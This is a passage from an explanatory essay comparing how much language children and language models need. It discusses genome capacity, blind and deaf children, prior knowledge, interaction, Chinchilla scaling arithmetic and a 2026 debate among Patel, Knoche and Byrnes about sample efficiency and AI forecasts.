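Qwen3.8's score with code can't be turned into an age either, because the children answered only 20 of the questions and had no computer. A program can solve a maze by checking every route, while a six-year-old does it by looking. The score is therefore good evidence that the system can solve the puzzles, but weaker evidence that it sees them as a child does.

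## Why do children need so much less language than models?

Evolution, earlier learning and help from other people probably all reduce the amount of language a child needs, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Unequal tests may also account for part of the data gap. Frank pointed out in 2023 that researchers often test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of support. But a large gap would remain even if everyone took the same tests, because human adults could at that time pass most of the tests designed for language models, and even keen readers had taken in about a thousand times less language than the models.

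### What evolution can pass on

Experiments with other apes are good evidence that what a learner is born with matters. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace placed a young chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and hired people to teach him sign language. In less than four years Nim learned about 125 signs but almost no grammar, and his longer sequences mostly repeated the same few signs. Most children learn a whole language with much less deliberate teaching, so humans must be born with something that makes language easy to learn.

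Frank describes two theories that might help explain the difference. One is that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and the other is that the structure of the brain makes such knowledge quick to acquire. Either would help children learn words, because a child who already sees the things on a table as separate objects has fewer possible meanings to consider for "cup".

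Infants only a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they expected it to stop. But by that age they have been awake for hundreds of hours and could have learned this. Newly hatched chicks are a better test because they have had less time to learn. They can recognise an object from new angles, but Pandey, Wood and Wood found that networks given a simulated chick's view learned to do the same, so this ability may not require inborn knowledge of objects.

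The size of the genome limits how much detail evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each one, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.75 gigabytes

*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each base pair. Two bits are enough, so the genome fits in about 750 megabytes. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument that the genome couldn't store a pretrained model. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much space as the genome. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

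The genome's limited capacity alone doesn't rule out a small amount of stored knowledge. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte, so three copies would fit in the genome.

Children also probably don't inherit much knowledge of language itself. A baby learns whichever language people around it use, so the genome can't contain the vocabulary of English. The genetic difference between people and chimpanzees is also small. Their DNA differs at about 35 million single positions, and a file listing them would be roughly 40 megabytes. Longer stretches of DNA that only one species has would add to this, but most of the differences probably have nothing to do with language.

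Patel argues that evolution supplied the architecture and goals of learning, and that each person learns the content within a lifetime. In machine learning terms, evolution found good hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) and good loss functions (the measures of error that training is designed to reduce). A few lines of code can specify both, even if the trained network fills a warehouse of disks.

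An experiment from 2026 shows that a compact prior containing no language can help a model learn language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* describes models that first trained on about 160 million tokens of changing patterns on a grid. A different random rule produced each sequence, so the model had to work out the rule from the earlier patterns to predict the next one. The models then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from random parameters. They also did better than models that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text. A program short enough to fit in a genome can generate all those patterns. The gain is tiny compared with the data gap between children and models, although evolution had far longer to find a good starting point.

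Inborn goals may help by making children seek out useful experience. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must explore several rooms before scoring many points, and early learning programs rewarded only for points made almost no progress. Agent57, a 2020 system from DeepMind, was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on this game and 56 others. The added rewards led it to explore, but it still needed billions of frames of play, far more experience than a person needs.

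### Learning language without sight or hearing

A child usually hears "cup" while seeing a cup, feeling its weight or tasting the juice in it. A model trained only on text must infer what cups are from the words that appear near "cup". Frank therefore lists sensory experience as another explanation of the gap. Lin and colleagues' experiment with shuffled captions supports the general idea, because their networks learned more about words when the words matched the pictures.

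Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf miss an enormous amount of sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes a similar argument about people who are both blind and deaf. He estimates that vision accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data that reach the brain, so a blind child would receive less than 1% as much as a sighted child.

Blind children tend to start talking later than sighted children. In 2024, Erin Campbell, Marisa Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared vocabulary checklists for 40 children born blind with those for 6,574 sighted children. The blind children varied widely, but on average they were about half a year behind in the number of words they said. Both groups said much the same kinds of words, with a similar share of words for concrete things.

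This delay is small compared with the data gap. At Frank's average rate, a child hears about 13.5 million running words by age two and another 3.4 million in the next six months. If a blind child needs those six months to reach a typical two-year-old's vocabulary, lack of sight has raised the language needed by about 25%.

That calculation leaves open the possibility that children need to connect words to the world, because other senses can replace sight. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who understood "look" as an instruction to explore with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she reached upwards and kept her head still. She had connected the word to a different experience from a sighted child's. Patel's objection is therefore strong against explanations that depend on the number of bytes a child receives, such as LeCun's, but weaker against the idea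 that children need some experience of what words refer to.

Deaf children can learn language through sight instead of hearing. Naomi Caselli, Jennie Pyers and Amy Lieberman found in 2021 that deaf children of hearing parents had vocabulary growth typical for their age if they encountered American Sign Language by six months. Children who have no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even if they have plenty of other sensory experience.

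There is less evidence from deafblind people. Helen Keller, the most famous example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, by which age an average child has heard about 11 million words. Her later achievements show that a person can acquire a rich language through touch, but she had already been exposed to speech. People who are deafblind from birth are harder to study, partly because the conditions responsible often also affect the brain.

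### What people know before they start

By the time children learn the word "ladder", they may already know that people climb things and fall off them. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge helps by preventing people from using it. They built a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and collects a key to open a door. Most people finish a game like this quickly because they can guess what everything does.

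The researchers then made versions of the game that looked different but followed the same rules. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others scattered distracting blocks around, disguised the ladders and platforms, made similar objects look different from each other, or turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to point the wrong way. Removing several cues about the objects at once raised the average time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Many players stopped reasoning and memorised which moves had killed them.

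A learning program with a reward for curiosity played a smaller version of the game. Removing the meanings of objects hardly affected it, because it had started without the knowledge that keys open doors. It slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike. In this game, people's knowledge of the world cut their playing time by at least a factor of ten. The true advantage was probably larger, since even in the hardest version people still understood that objects persist and that pressing a button makes something happen.

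This kind of knowledge can explain why children need fewer words than models, but not why they would need less total experience. A child who has spent a year handling cups may need to hear "cup" only a few times, but that year of handling is also experience. A text-only model has to learn about both the world and how people talk about it from words alone.

Patel's main objection is that pretrained models have also learned a great deal before they start a new task, yet still need huge amounts of practice. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times in a common form of reinforcement learning, where training favours the attempts that succeed.

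Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong essay on how much data reaches a child's brain, replies that pretrained models can also learn quickly, since a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. Both descriptions are accurate, but reading a manual is in-context learning, while the thousands of attempts change the model's parameters. A student who reads something once can learn in a way that is closer to a parameter change, and earlier knowledge alone doesn't explain how.

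### Conversation and curiosity

Language models usually learn from a fixed collection of text, but children can influence what they hear next. Rowland, Westermann and colleagues argue that children actively build their language, and that each new skill lets them get more from their surroundings. For example, a baby who has learned to walk can carry a toy to an adult, who will probably name it.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that compare learning from a live person with learning from a recording. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had American nine-month-olds play with Mandarin speakers for 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards, the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Babies who got the same amount of Mandarin from video or audio recordings showed no learning on the test.

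In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested whether children learn more from live speakers than from recordings because live speakers respond to them. They taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months, either in person, over video chat or with a recording of somebody else's video chat. The children learned from the video chat but not from the recording. Both showed a face on a screen, so the speaker's replies seem to have made the difference.

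Children also choose what to investigate. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, some 11-month-olds saw a toy apparently roll through a solid wall or float in the air. They then learned a new fact about that toy more readily than babies who had seen it behave normally. Babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it.

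A learner can need far less data if it chooses the right questions. Suppose you have to find a hidden point on a line one metre long, and for any position you try, somebody tells you whether the point is to the left or right. If you always try the middle of the remaining stretch, ten questions narrow the point down to a millimetre, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the positions are random, you need about 2,000 to get equally close on average. Language is far less orderly than a line, and toddlers don't ask perfect questions, so nobody knows how much of this advantage carries over to children learning language.

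The main difficulty for this explanation is that young children in some communities learn to talk even though people address little speech to them. The explanation could still hold, because these children choose what to watch, take part in daily life and have siblings and other children who talk to them, but it means that one-to-one conversation with adults isn't essential. The experiments also measured whether children learned a particular sound or word, not how many million words of input they would have needed without a partner.

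Researchers haven't yet got similar benefits from giving small models a teacher, and results from the BabyLM interaction track were disappointing. Frank points out that interaction already helps large models. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and Frank thinks this is probably why ChatGPT responded so appropriately in conversation. But this training comes after the model has been trained on text, so it can't explain how a model could learn language from less text.

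### Would a larger model need less text?

Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain may be larger than any of them. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, with the estimated 5 trillion parameters of a leading model, a ratio of 20. Knoche uses about 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters, a ratio of 15. Both comparisons treat a synapse as equivalent to a parameter because no better conversion is available.

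A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 makes it possible to estimate what the extra size is worth. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

This is the scaling law that Frank's small models followed, with an extra term for *N*, the number of parameters. *L* is again the average surprisal, and *D* is the amount of training text, here in tokens. *E* is the surprisal that remains however large *N* and *D* become. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results. The second term is the surprisal added by the model's limited size, and the third is the surprisal added by limited data.

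The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less text. The best balance is the point at which such a change reduces one penalty by as much as it raises the other:

α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

At this point, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. Now suppose the model could have unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and a smaller dataset *D*′ gives the same surprisal if its data penalty equals the old total:

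*B*/*D*′<sup>β</sup> = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a reduction in data of about 8.5 times. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and re-estimated the constants at about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a reduction of about 7 times. With the original constants, a model with 20 times as many parameters, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about 4.5 times less data.

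Patel rounds the limit to ten and concludes that making current models larger can't close a gap of thousands or millions, so people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The limit depends on starting with the best balance of size and data, and many models don't. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models may exceed the recommended amount by up to 100 times. A model like that has a large size penalty, so unlimited parameters would help it more:

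*D*/*D*′ = [1 + (β/α) × 100<sup>β</sup>]<sup>1/β</sup>

This gives a reduction by a factor of about 140 with the original constants and 180 with the revised ones. Patel's figure of ten is much too low for such a model, though even a factor of 180 is far short of the whole gap.

Applying the formula to something like a brain is also a huge extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. A person with 100 trillion synapses who takes in 200 million words has half a million synapses for every word, whereas the recommended balance for a model is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. The formula also adds the two penalties together, which assumes that they are independent. Orhan's formula for vision multiplies its terms instead, so a larger network gains more from each hour of video.

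In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes that greatly oversized networks could learn in a qualitatively different way. A network with too many parameters for its data normally tends to memorise the data. But some networks that have memorised their training examples later learn a general rule and start to get new examples right, a change researchers call grokking. Gwern suggests encouraging this with large parameter changes at each training step and strong measures against memorisation. If the idea works, a brain's large size and small amount of data would be an advantage. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and the Chinchilla law shows no such change.

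Surprisal is also an odd standard for judging people. Even early language models predicted the next token better than people do, so a person could learn to converse from very little language and still have high surprisal. We can use the formula to estimate how much text a model needs to match another model's predictions, but children don't have to predict that well to talk.

### Getting more from the same text

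Developers had little reason to limit how much text they used while they could always get more from the web. That has started to change, and researchers have tested how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computation is plentiful. The simplest method is to train on the same text repeatedly. Training on it four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but further repeats help less.

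In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford looked for the limit of this approach using 200 million tokens, close to Patel's estimate of what a person takes in between birth and adulthood. Larger models and more repeats eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised the text. They fixed this by pulling the parameters towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating from their results, they estimated that with unlimited computation the combined method would need about a fifth as much data as their standard one.

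Another 2025 method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, has a model write extra training text. It finds pairs of similar documents in the collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and then uses that model to produce new documents. The researchers compared this with simply repeating the original text, using models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters. The new documents brought up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. (A separate model, trained on other data, helped to find the pairs.)

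Both methods reduce the amount of text a model needs by doing more computation on it, and people may do something similar when they replay or think over an experience. The gains so far are much smaller than the gap in data between children and models. Heavy selection also has limits. Patel and Han report that repeating a small, carefully filtered collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

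### The dispute in June 2026

Patel, in an essay on the "data black hole", and Knoche, in a LessWrong essay, came to nearly opposite conclusions about the gap. Patel thinks models have barely become more efficient at learning from their training data in recent years, and that developers have mostly improved the data. Reinforcement learning fits this account because a model's successful attempts become new training examples. Knoche, who was mainly answering Byrnes, thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. For example, Knoche describes people who learn to drive in 30 hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

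Patel and Han later tested the importance of data directly by training small models with the best public methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Patel's account of where progress came from, at least for small models. But the result measures savings in computation, not in examples, so it doesn't show how far models are from a child's efficiency.

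Knoche argues that the main technique models are missing already exists. Some game-playing systems learn to predict the consequences of their actions, then use those predictions to practise without playing the real game. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours and beat the human score on 15 of them. It failed badly at some games that require long exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points and the human score was about 70,000.

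Byrnes replied that imagined practice still counts as practice. The chess and Go program AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes would want to know that number even if nearly all the games had happened inside a learned model of the rules. A person who replays a memory or imagines a game of chess is also mostly not paying attention to the world, which leaves less time for real experience.

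Byrnes's reply about driving is harder to answer. He agrees that it's unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with all of a self-driving company's data. He proposes a fair test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive that way. If one could, somebody would have done it, because it would be much easier than what the companies actually do.

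Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, or about 17,500 hours if the car drove day and night. The program would start without the years of experience a person has before learning to drive, so this isn't absurdly inefficient, but it is a different test from the one Byrnes described. Knoche also blames the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. By Knoche's count, the brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. That could explain why the finished network drives worse than a person, but a developer could still use a larger computer for Byrnes's test.

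Byrnes expects somebody to discover a much better learning algorithm, and guesses that one consumer graphics card would then be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Knoche instead expects the gap to close through larger models, imagined practice and other methods that use more computation, so training would still require a lot of hardware. If so, governments could still control advanced AI by controlling access to computing power.

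Neither Patel nor Knoche thinks AI has to learn as efficiently as people to be useful. Training a model to do an accountant's common tasks may take far more examples than training an accountant, but the developer can then use that model in billions of sessions. In June, Patel expected jobs full of unfamiliar problems to be harder to automate, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

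### Patel's shorter forecasts

By November, Patel expected much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put that at least most of a decade away.

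The change came from AI's progress, not from evidence that models had started to learn like children. Patel had watched AI go from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models do best. A program can check whether a new training method lowers a model's surprisal, much as it can check a proof, and AI researchers can use the method without first understanding why it works. Patel also cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

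The forecast is compatible with the June essay, which described the plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel has changed only the estimate of how soon the first step will happen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job.

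Patel suggests measuring progress on those abilities by timing how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people took more than ten times as long when a game's keys and ladders no longer looked like keys and ladders, so a test with only familiar-looking games would measure prior knowledge as well as learning speed.
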